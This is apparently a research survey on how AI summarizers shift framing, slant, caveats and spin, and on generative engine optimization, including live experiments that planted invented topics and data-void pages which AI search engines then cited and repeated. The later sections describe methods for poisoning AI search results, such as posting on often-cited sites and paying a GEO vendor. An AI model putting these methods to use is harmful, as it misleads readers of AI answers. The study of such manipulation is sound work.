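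If half of a system's summaries were labelled as framed, its corrected rate would therefore be 47%. The corrected rates for human summaries were about 53% for political stories and 31% for health and science stories. Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, had higher rates. Small models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models trained on summaries from the same BBC collection had rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training.

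The comparison with human writers is weaker than the size of the benchmark suggests. The correction is the same for every system, so if the jury tends to label fluent prose as framed, the corrected rates for the most fluent models will still be too high. The experts checked no human-written summaries, so the correction may not be accurate for the human baseline. Length could also affect the comparison, since framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, while the human summaries were single sentences.

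The benchmark also doesn't label the framing of the articles themselves, so its results cannot separate steering from drift. For example, if the BBC called the meat sales a scandal, the system passed on that framing. If the BBC did not, the system added its own.

### Political slant in live browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) measured the political slant of both articles and their summaries. In February and March 2026, they used the built-in summarizers of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 rated each text on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

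Summaries were more neutral than the source for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. When an article was neutral, 94.7% of summaries were too. Summaries reduced anger more often than political slant, doing so for 56.1% of the articles that expressed it. GPT-5.2's political slant labels matched a human's for only 80% of a small sample, so some of the apparent changes are probably labeling errors. Still, these summarizers reduced slant much more often than they added it, and most summaries of slanted articles were about as slanted as the originals.

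Some kinds of slant may be easier to remove than others. Summaries toned down 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans but 22.6% of unfavorable ones. After reading 20 articles and their summaries, the researchers suggested that praise often consists of positive wording and selective quotation, while criticism tends to be part of an article's substance. If so, summaries should preserve an author's choice of facts better than the author's adjectives. But the rates for Democrats were almost equal (34.9% for favorable articles and 33.3% for unfavorable ones), so the explanation is incomplete at best.

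The browser also affected the slant of the summary. Edge's summaries were more neutral than the original for 53% of right-leaning articles, compared with 19% for Comet's. Edge sometimes introduced its summary as "neutral", more often for pro-Republican articles (6.6%) than for pro-Democratic ones (1.9%). An author cannot know which browser a reader will use.

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) also report a drift towards the political center. They asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for faithful summaries of 1,000 articles, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries' political leaning. Even for the best model, only 44% of summaries got the same label as the source, compared with 33% expected from guessing. But when the nine models, including Gemini, labeled full articles, none was right more than 48% of the time, so Gemini might have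 missed a slant that was still in the summary.

### Missing caveats

Scientists usually limit their claims to the people and conditions they studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined whether summaries preserve these limits. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a claim as broad if it had any of these features:

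- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense, as when an abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated".
- It recommended an action, as when an abstract supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for certain heart patients and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

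Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad claim. The table shows the share of summaries that did.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to make broad claims, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the study. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

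They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is reasonable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about the same as ChatGPT-4.5. It was only one point lower, and ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts was just significant (p = 0.047, against 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

Not all of these changes would mislead a reader, since a change of tense counts as much as an invented recommendation. With a simple request, the four older models turned findings into recommendations in only 1.5% to 3% of summaries. One of the more serious changes involved an abstract reporting that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

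Writers can condense a text without broadening its claims. NEJM Journal Watch's expert-written summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly broader than the articles, and the models' odds of making a broad claim were almost five times the experts'. However, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how models change certainty when they rewrite text, cites research showing that people writing press releases, news stories and social media posts do not faithfully preserve words such as "likely" and "doubtful".

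Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the abstracts, so their result measures drift in the summaries. It still matters to authors because a carefully limited claim may lose its limits when summarized. There seems to be no direct replication on newer models. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), examined how laypeople, scientists and models interpret claims about whole categories, not how often summaries contain them.

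The browser summaries in 2026 still lost some qualifications. One article said Donald Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with Nikki Haley or her supporters, but one summary said he had made none. Xia and colleagues also examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but had fearful summaries in all three browsers. The most common reason was that the summaries stated criticism or threats more directly, with weaker hedging. When neutral articles had negative summaries, the summaries had mostly left out mitigating context.

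*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after compression. Conversational hedges tended to become less frequent, while formal ones did not show the same decline and sometimes increased slightly. A caveat might therefore be more likely to stay in a summary if the speaker says "it is possible that" rather than "I sort of think". But the counts do not show whether compression removed only the hedge or the whole statement.

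*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark that includes summaries for doctors taking over a patient's care, avoids this problem by tracking individual diagnoses. For each uncertain diagnosis, it records whether the summary keeps the uncertainty, reduces it, increases it or states the diagnosis as fact. The same method could show whether a "probably" in a meeting transcript survives in the summary.

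### Two versions of the same trial

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean wording or selective reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the evidence supports. To measure steering, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, used two versions of 30 cancer trial abstracts. The trials had found no significant benefit on their main measures, but the original abstracts were written with spin. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin, keeping its length within 25 words of the original.

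The researchers had 22 models summarize the spun and unspun versions of each abstract at a fifth-grade reading level. Three models then read the summaries and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.47 points higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The differences between the abstracts themselves were similar, so most of the spin carried over into the summaries. The researchers could not establish whether the models also amplified it.

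This is the clearest evidence that an author's slant can pass into a summary, but the slant might influence human readers less. When cancer experts rated the original abstracts in the earlier study, spin raised their scores by only 0.71 points, compared with an average of 3.38 for the models. Yun and colleagues did not ask human readers to rate the summaries.

The two versions also differed in more than wording. In one published pair, the version without spin omitted a comparison that slightly favored the new treatment and added death rates and another result that showed no significant difference. Authors choose both the wording and which results to include, so the combined effect still counts as steering. But the experiment cannot show how much effect a phrase such as "at least as effective" would have if the facts stayed the same.

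The effect was smaller in a second test with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and the three judges' scores for the two versions differed by 0.80 to 1.70 points. Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to having a model do the rewriting. GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in place, which would make the two versions more alike.

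## Experiments on rewriting pages for AI search

Researchers have tested content shaping most often on web pages. In a typical experiment, they add statistics, quotations or a more confident tone to a page, give it to a model along with competing pages, and check whether the model's answer uses the edited page more. The first results were impressive, but tests on newer models have mostly failed to reproduce them.

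### The study that named GEO

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined the term generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). Their simulated search engine took the top five Google results for a question, gave GPT-3.5 the text of all five at once, and had it write an answer with citations. For each of 1,000 test questions, a language model rewrote one randomly chosen page in nine ways, while the other four stayed the same.

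Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, is the share of the answer's text that cites a page, with more weight for earlier sentences:

score = sum of [words in sentence × e^(−position of sentence / number of sentences)] / words in the whole answer

The sum covers every sentence that cites the page. If a sentence cites several pages, each gets an equal share of its words. In a five-sentence answer, a citation in the first sentence counts about 2.2 times as much as one in the last, if both sentences are the same length. The researchers then scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100.

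| Version of the page | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 |
| More fluent | 24.7 |
| Sources cited | 24.6 |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 |
| More authoritative | 21.3 |
| Unusual words added | 20.5 |
| Search keywords added | 17.7 |

The well-known claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) raises visibility by "up to 40%" comes mainly from the result for quotations, which raised a page's visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. The page gained 7.9 percentage points, all of them lost by the other four pages. If we ignore position, that is a rise from about 39 to 54 words in a 200-word answer.

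All five pages were in the context window from the start, so the experiment could not show whether a rewrite makes a page easier or harder to find. The researchers also did not count clicks. Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, that people often turn the 40% figure into a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

Martinez also points out that there was no strong check on whether the added statistics and references were true. In one published example, a page about robots and jobs gained the phrase "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and its visibility rose by 65.5%. Publishers who want to stay accurate may not have a figure like this to add.

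In another example, an authoritative rewrite of a page about the Jacksonville Jaguars began with the cue phrase "It is important to note that", and the page's visibility rose by 89.1%. But the researchers chose this example to illustrate a success, and the rewrite changed other wording too. Averaged over all the questions, authoritative wording raised the share by only 2 points, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement.

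They also tried some of the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1. According to Martinez, this test used 200 questions and supplied the pages as uploaded files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either.

### Statistics and quotations on newer models

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, with more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three domains covered product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books), and the other three covered questions about general web content, news and debates. The test measured how many places a page moved up in the model's order of citations after a rewrite, so a page that went from fourth to second gained two places.

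With GPT-4o mini, the paper reports significant gains in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain, though its table lists ten methods, which would make 60 combinations. None of the three involved statistics or quotations. Two came from placing a summary at the top of the page, which gained 0.36 places for retail products and 0.24 for video games. The third came from applying many edits at once to retail pages, which gained 0.18. No rewrite produced a significant gain in any question-answering domain, or for Claude 3.5 Haiku in any domain.

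Some pages moved far up or down, which the averages do not show. The summary left 61.0% of retail products in the same place, moved 26.2% up and 12.8% down. The statistical test checked only for improvement, so it could not detect harm. Adding statistics may well have been harmful, since on debate questions it moved pages back by an average of 0.80 places with GPT-4o mini and 0.85 with Claude.

Moving a page to the front of the context window worked much better than any rewrite. With GPT-4o mini, the moved page gained 2.77 places for retail products and 0.87 for general web questions. Puerto and colleagues call this the effect of traditional search engine optimization, but they put the pages in first place directly, while a real publisher would have to earn the top search rank.

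*E-GEO* (2025) reports more encouraging results for shopping. It introduces an e-commerce testbed in which researchers improved the rewriting prompt over repeated rounds, and it claims to find "universally effective strategies". Puerto and colleagues' three significant gains were also for products, so product listings may respond to rewriting better than other pages do. But a strategy that works across product searches may not work for news or medical questions, and a prompt tuned on a particular set of models may depend on behavior that later models lack.

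Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues to the choice of measure, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. They are right about that, but they also say that the position-adjusted scores in Aggarwal and colleagues' study show a general decrease. In fact, those scores rose for eight of the nine rewrites and are only slightly lower than the unadjusted scores, for example 27.2 compared with 27.8 for quotations.

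*Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) provides the best evidence that the measure is not the whole explanation. It kept the position-adjusted share but changed the models. Bajemon and Rochet added quotations, statistics or cited sources to one of five pages and tested ten model families, including GPT-5.5. Their control was the same page with neutral filler of equal length. The table compares their results with those from 2023, in percentage points.

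| Addition | 2023 study | Ten newer model families | 95% interval for the newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +7.9 | −0.33 | −0.84 to +0.17 |
| Statistics | +5.9 | −0.28 | −0.97 to +0.43 |
| Cited sources | +5.3 | −0.79 | −1.53 to −0.14 |

Bajemon and Rochet compare their figures, which are in percentage points, with relative gains of 42.6%, 32.8% and 27.7%, and this exaggerates the contrast. The contrast is still very large, because the upper end of their interval for quotations is 0.17 points and the original figure was 7.9.

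Both researchers work for TW3 Partners, whose own score for rating web pages rewards quotations and statistics, so the result is inconvenient for them. A more serious limitation is that a program inserted the additions by fixed rules, while Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model rewrite the page, which may have fitted the new material in more naturally. The experiment also shows that a small sample can mislead. After 41 questions, one model seemed to give pages with quotations an extra 2.7 points, but after 100 questions the gain was 0.5.

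### Targeted repairs

In December 2026, the trade publication Search Engine Journal reported another result in which adding statistics and quotations barely changed AI citations. *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which targeted fixes did more. The study is very probably *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, whose results match this description.

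The study tested each of 204 web pages with 40 questions that had not been used in the rewriting. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question from the target page and five others, and the researchers recorded whether it cited the target page at all.

| Version of the page | Cited, citations written with the answer | Cited, evidence selected first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Quotations added | 59.0% | 60.0% |
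| Statistics added | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| More authoritative | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Simpler language | 71.1% | 65.3% |
| Targeted repairs | 79.5% | 70.0% |

In the second column of results, the model first selected evidence from the pages and then wrote the answer around it. Adding statistics and quotations gained a few points under one method and lost a fraction of a point under the other, so any benefit depends on how the search engine is built. Simplifying the language worked surprisingly well, but in *C-SEO Bench* it never shifted a page's place among the citations by more than about a tenth of a position with GPT-4o mini.

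The targeted repairs came from AgentGEO, a program that compares an uncited page with one the model did cite, identifies what is probably missing and edits the relevant passage. It then reruns the search and tries another repair if the page is still uncited. The comparison with generic rewriting is not quite fair, because AgentGEO had access to competing pages and could test its edits on the simulated engine. Few authors can test edits on the engine their readers use, though they could build a similar one.

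To find out why pages go uncited, the researchers classified 949 pairs of cited and uncited pages that had come up for the same question. In 65.5% of pairs, the uncited page did not match what the question asked, for example because it explained British tax deadlines to someone asking about American ones. Technical problems accounted for another 23.6%, and poor presentation for only 5.4%. These figures probably understate presentation problems, because each page was counted only under the first problem that applied on a fixed list, and presentation came near the end. Even so, they suggest why a better style does little for most uncited pages, which don't match the question.

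### When a rewrite makes a page harder to find

*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested both retrieval and citation on a search engine covering 171,003 web pages. The engine found candidates with BM25, a formula that ranks text by how well its words match the query. A model then reranked the candidates, and GPT-5 mini wrote an answer from the top ten.

For each question, the researchers picked one of the ten pages given to GPT-5 mini, rewrote it without using the question, put it back in the collection and searched again. The table shows averages over ten rewriting methods.

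| What they rewrote | In the top 20 after the first search | In the top ten after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, description, headings and markup | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |

Rewriting the body text lowered all three figures. Some rewrites replaced common words with rarer ones, such as "sleeping" with "somnolence". BM25 ranked these pages lower because people who ask about sleep rarely type that word.

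The top-ten figures are weaker evidence against rewriting than they appear. The researchers chose only pages already in the top ten, so no rewrite could move a page into that group. In 5.8% of cases, the page slipped from tenth to eleventh and dropped out of the context window. An equally small rise might have brought an eleventh-place page into the window. This objection does not apply to the first search, where the original pages were in the top 20 only 58% of the time, so rewriting could have moved more of them in.

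The worst result came from AutoGEO, a method from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). It rewrites pages according to rules that a program derived from the preferences of AI search engines. To see how such a rewrite can help at one stage and hurt overall, it is useful to split the chance of a citation in two:

chance of citation = chance of reaching the model × chance of citation once there

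For AutoGEO, the calculation is:

- before the rewrite, 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50
- after the rewrite, 0.58 × 0.67 = 0.39

After rewriting, the citation rate rose from 50% to 67% among pages that still reached GPT-5 mini. But only 58% of the rewritten pages reached it, so the overall citation rate fell by 11 percentage points. The pages that reached the model would have needed a citation rate of 86% to break even. The overall loss would not have shown up in an experiment with a fixed set of pages.

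The rise to 67% may not be due to the rewrite. Pages that stayed in the top ten were probably the most relevant, and GPT-5 mini might have cited their original versions more than half the time. The researchers could check this by comparing the original citation rates of the pages that stayed with those of the pages that dropped out.

The damage also depends on how the search engine finds pages. When Kim and colleagues replaced BM25 with dense retrieval, which compares the meanings of texts, body rewrites lowered the share of pages in the top 20 only from 68% to 66% on average. For AutoGEO, the drop was also about 2 points, compared with 21 under BM25. The overall loss might therefore be much smaller in an engine that relies mainly on meaning, but they did not report final citation rates for this version.

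Rewriting the title, description, headings and markup helped pages in the first search because it added more names and likely query terms to those fields. The model still took most of its cited passages from the body, so Kim and colleagues designed a method that adds key terms to the fields and puts a clear main claim at the start of the body. This raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, the best result in their tests. However, they developed the method after studying results from the same benchmark.

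AgentGEO's repairs also improved both retrieval and citation in a smaller search test. With 50 competing pages and room for ten in the context window, they raised the target page's chance of reaching the model from 51.7% to 67.4%, and its citation rate once there from 85.2% to 89.4%. A rewrite can therefore improve both, but a publisher who tests only citation cannot know whether the rewrite hurt retrieval. In ChatGPT searches, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that statistics were more strongly linked to retrieval (an odds ratio of 2.11) than to citation (1.17), although this correlation does not show that adding statistics would help.

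### Two pages that differ in one respect

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tried to isolate the effects of single features. All three work for Sprinklr, which sells marketing and customer service software, and its teams tried out a checklist the three made from their results.

The experiment started with 100 product reviews, whose brand names were replaced with invented ones so that a model could not favor a familiar brand. GPT-4o then produced pairs of pages that were meant to differ in only one of 18 factors, such as whether they stated a price. Six models received each pair as if a web search had returned it, and the experiment measured which page the answer cited first.

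Each factor had 80 pairs. The researchers tested each pair with three versions of the question, in both orders, and ran every combination five times:

80 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 trials

Position needed only half as many trials as the other factors, because order was itself the factor being tested. There were 42,000 trials per model and 252,000 in total, but the 80 pairs for each factor came from only 20 articles. The statistical model allowed for similarities between trials of the same pair, but not between the four pairs made from the same article, so the results are probably less certain than the published significance tests imply.

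The table shows odds ratios for eight of the factors. A ratio of 5 means that, for a typical pair, a model cites the first-named version first in about five out of six trials.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second position | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 2,002 | 1,795 | >10,000 |
| Recent or old date | >10,000 | >10,000 | 68.7 | 14.4 | 1,494 | >10,000 |
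| Price or no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 36.1 | 7.82 | 6.26 | 30.4 |
| Confident or hedged | 599 | 754 | 10.6 | 2.67 | 5.44 | 4.75 |
| Evidence or no evidence | 8.00 | >10,000 | 46.3 | 2.73 | 5.91 | 2.09 |
| Neutral or promotional | 1.45 | 362 | 2.02 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| Structured or dense | 1.68 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Organized or scattered | 2.21 | 3.87 | 2.49 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.57 |

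Vishwakarma and colleagues describe relevance, price, a recent date and position as "gatekeepers" with odds ratios above 100 in all six models. But in their own table, the odds ratio for price exceeds 100 only for Gemini and Claude, and is between 6.26 and 36.1 for the other four. The ratio for a recent date is also not above 100 for Kimi and GPT-5. (The table's "GPT-5" may be the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, which the text lists instead.) Stating a price seems to help, but their claim that leaving it out will "eliminate citation odds" is not generally true.

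Confident pages beat hedged ones in all six models, which seems to conflict with the finding by Wan, Wallace and Klein that extra confidence did not help. But the hedging in this experiment was extreme. One confident page described a robot vacuum that "delivers exceptional cleaning with 30,000 Pa suction", while its rival described one that "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction". The result is a good reason to avoid hedging this heavily, but it does not show that authors should delete an ordinary "probably" or that making normal prose bolder would help.

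Promotional language was usually a slight disadvantage, but the effect was statistically significant in only two or three models. Claude's ratio of 362 is one of 17 estimates, out of 108, that carried a warning that the statistical model had not fitted properly. Structure had no consistent effect: two models leaned towards the structured page, three towards dense paragraphs, and Claude was almost neutral.

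Page order may have hidden small effects like these. If a model nearly always cites the first page it reads, whether that page is structured or dense, swapping the order will make the two versions appear equal. The researchers adjusted for order, but this cannot recover preferences that rarely changed the model's answer.

The design also explains why some ratios are so high. The two pages contained nearly the same information, and 86.4% of answers cited only one address, so a minor advantage could decide which page was cited. Real search results differ in many ways, so the same feature should matter less. This may be why evidence helped in these pairs, although added statistics and quotations did little among five or six different pages.

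### When competitors rewrite their pages too

Most of these experiments changed one page and left competing pages unchanged. Martinez points out that the results may not hold once everyone adopts a method, because one page can only gain a larger share of an answer if other pages' shares shrink.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page cited more sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the page it had ranked first lost 30.3%. They took this as a sign that GEO could help small publishers compete with large ones. But each percentage is relative to the page's own starting share. If, hypothetically, the first page started with 30% of the answer and the fifth with 8%, a shift of about 9 points would produce both changes. The shares would be more equal, but the first page's would still be larger. The finding also applies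 only to small publishers whose pages Google already ranks in the top five.

Puerto and colleagues varied the share of pages that used a method from 10% to 100%. Average gains shrank steadily and approached zero when every page used it. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because if an answer cites the same ten pages before and after, they still fill places one to ten, and the average change is zero however good the method is. The useful result is the decline at partial adoption, which suggests that an early adopter would not keep the full gain once competitors used the method too.

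Rewriting can also help readers even when the average gain is zero. If all ten product pages added prices, none would gain on the others, but the answer could become more useful. If all ten instead added the same sort of decorative quotation, their owners would have spent money without gaining an advantage, but none could safely stop if a page without quotations then fell behind.

### Four meanings of visibility

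Some of these studies seem to conflict only because they measured different things. A model can cite a page first, cite it somewhere in the answer, cite it several times, or devote a large share of the answer to it. A rewrite can change one of these without changing the others.

Selvam and Ghosh found that headings and lists brought a page more citations per answer but had no clear effect on whether GPT-5.4 cited it at all. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that structure had no consistent effect on which page a model cited first. Both findings can be right, because a model may cite a well-organized page more often when it would have cited that page anyway.

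The same distinction helps explain why results on position differ. A higher place in the context window strongly affected which page a model cited first, but Selvam and Ghosh could not establish that it made GPT-5.4 more likely to cite a page at all. An answer with many citations can include pages from further down the list. The experiments also used different models and pages, so the difference in what they measured is probably not the only reason.

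Martinez argues that the findings of Aggarwal and colleagues can be reconciled with those of Puerto and colleagues in this way too. But the results for statistics and quotations disagree even when the studies measure the same outcome.

| Study | Outcome | Quotations added | Statistics added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Position-adjusted share of text | +7.9 points | +5.9 points |
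| Bajemon and Rochet | Position-adjusted share of text | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
| *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* | Position-adjusted share of text | −0.2 points | +0.9 points |
| *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* | Any citation | +2.4 points | +3.9 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Any citation, including the search stage | −3 points | −2 points |
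| Puerto and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Places gained in the order of citations | −0.19 to +0.06 | −0.80 to 0.00 |

The first three rows use essentially the same measure, yet only the 2023 study found a large gain. The most likely explanation is the model, as GPT-3.5 may have relied on ready-made quotations and figures more than its successors do. The way researchers rewrote the pages could also matter, as could the length of the additions, which Aggarwal and colleagues did not control for. Running the original 2023 pages through a current model would isolate the effect of the model. Until someone does, the 40% figure is best treated as a result about GPT-3.5.

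None of the four outcomes measures whether a particular statement reached the reader. An answer can cite a page for its least important sentence, or repeat the page's main argument and cite another source. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore separates selection, which is whether an engine cites a page, from absorption, which is how much the page influences the answer. Its absorption score combines signs such as repetition and similar wording. Martinez objects that these signs do not prove influence, since two pages may contain the same fact in similar words. He suggests generating the answer with and without the page and comparing the facts in the two answers. To measure the inclusion effect of a single statement directly, an experimenter could remove only that statement from the page.

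## What happens on live AI search engines

In most experiments on rewriting pages, researchers gave the model a fixed set of pages. On a live AI search engine, a page first has to compete with the rest of the web, and the operator can change the model or the ranking at any time. To see how much of the laboratory effect remains, some researchers have published their own pages and waited for the engines to find them. Others have collected hundreds of thousands of citations and looked for features the cited pages share. Publishing a page works surprisingly often when nobody else has written about the subject. On established subjects, the page features GEO guides recommend seem to matter little.

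### Posting invented topics

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented subjects so that they could trace any later mention to their own posts. These included a split keyboard and the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced a fault in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. They also wrote about a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and included an invented statistic as a marker.

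In April 2026, they posted an article on each topic on nine public sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They chose sites that AI search engines already cited often and that accepted posts from ordinary users. Of the 22 publishing sites they tested, 15 had low or medium barriers for new accounts. For seven days they asked ten engines, six of them Chinese, about the topics.

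Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the posts and 7.5% repeated an invented name or figure. The published rates for each topic are much higher because they only count answers from the day an engine first cited a post on that topic. They measure how consistently an engine cites a post it has found, but leave out the engines that never found it. The last column of this table estimates the rate for all answers, assuming each topic accounted for a third of them.

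| Topic | Engines that cited it | Cited, from first citation onward | Cited, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | about 39% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | about 9% |
| Opinion on a real question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | about 5% |

The keyboard and the protocol were both fictional, but engines cited the keyboard far less. This is probably because the keyboard questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, which an engine can answer with real keyboards, while only the invented articles could explain the protocol. Liu and colleagues caution that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so they cannot isolate one cause.

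They then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, each with one post on YouTube and two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. Nine of the ten spread. Engines cited the posts in 32.4% of 2,100 answers and repeated a marker in 28.8%. The most successful topic, a photography project, reached eight engines and 58.1% of answers.

The failure was an aroma storage box, which appeared in none of its 210 answers. Liu and colleagues inspected the answers and concluded that the engines had probably misread or rewritten the name. Success also depended on the engine. DeepSeek cited none of the thirteen topics in these two tests.

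### Choosing a site and posting more often

The choice of site made a large difference. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that engines often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always surfaced first. On the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog produced no citation within a week.

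Posting more articles on the same site, a form of repetition, seemed to increase citations. The researchers invented six devices and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu. Total citations rose from 24 for the device with one article to 128 for the device with 20, about five times the citations from 20 times as many articles. Each number of articles went with a different device, so some of the increase may come from the topics.

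These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of wording or format. Every article used the same template, with short paragraphs, subheadings, a question-and-answer section and at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or attributed quotations, so plain prose might have worked just as well.

Authors may also find it hard to withdraw what they publish. After 11 days, the researchers deleted all 27 articles from the first experiment, but ByteDance's engine Doubao kept citing the protocol for the remaining four days of the test.

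Authors can pay a commercial service to do all this. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. This single purchase shows that such services can work, but not how often they do.

### One page in a data void

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or nothing reliable. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers filled 56 data voids with one web page each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) cited the page, listed it as a source or repeated its content.

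The kind of gap mattered. This table gives the share of answers that included the page, calculated from the study's results for each page.

| Kind of gap | Example | Answers that included the page |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim about a recent event | Why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are red | 49% |
| New term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 33% |
| Outdated term with a new meaning | "Heart balm actions" as claims for emotional security | 29% |
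| New name for a known concept | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 27% |
| Question that assumes a conspiracy | Why governments use 5G towers to push people to rural areas | 19% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences such as where they had hosted the pages, recent events still ranked first and conspiracy questions last. The researchers suggest that engines favor recent material and may respond more cautiously to loaded questions, but tested neither explanation.

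Hosting had the strongest effect. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, compared with 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand. The 15 pages on new sites that they left for search engines to discover never appeared. An author with a new website therefore needs to get the page indexed before worrying about style.

The experiment also tested five GEO features: an early summary, statistics, inline citations, accurate technical terms and safety guidance. The researchers included all five on 46 pages and none on the other ten. They found no measurable difference in how well the two groups did, though they had expected the plain pages to do worse. The odds ratio for pages with the features was 0.91 relative to the average of the two groups (p = 0.455), or about 0.82 when the groups are compared directly. The features also made almost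 no difference to whether an answer that used the page included a warning about it (odds ratio 1.02).

The researchers conclude that they can rule out a twofold effect, which is probably too strong. Their model estimates that pages differed a great deal for reasons it does not capture, with a variance of about 1.9 in the logarithm of the odds. With groups of 10 and 46 pages, that variation alone gives the comparison a standard error of

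√(1.9 × (1/10 + 1/46)) ≈ 0.48

The 95% interval for the direct comparison should then run from about 0.3 to 2.1, not from 0.49 to 1.38 as the published figures imply, so GEO features could still help or harm considerably. The evidence for the hosting effect is much stronger, because the gap between no appearances and 56% is far larger than this uncertainty.

Asking skeptical questions gave readers little protection. Answers cited the page or used its content 28% of the time after skeptical questions and 31% after neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the answers that did so included a caveat more often after skeptical questions (41%) than after neutral ones (16%).

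### Why an empty topic is the easiest case

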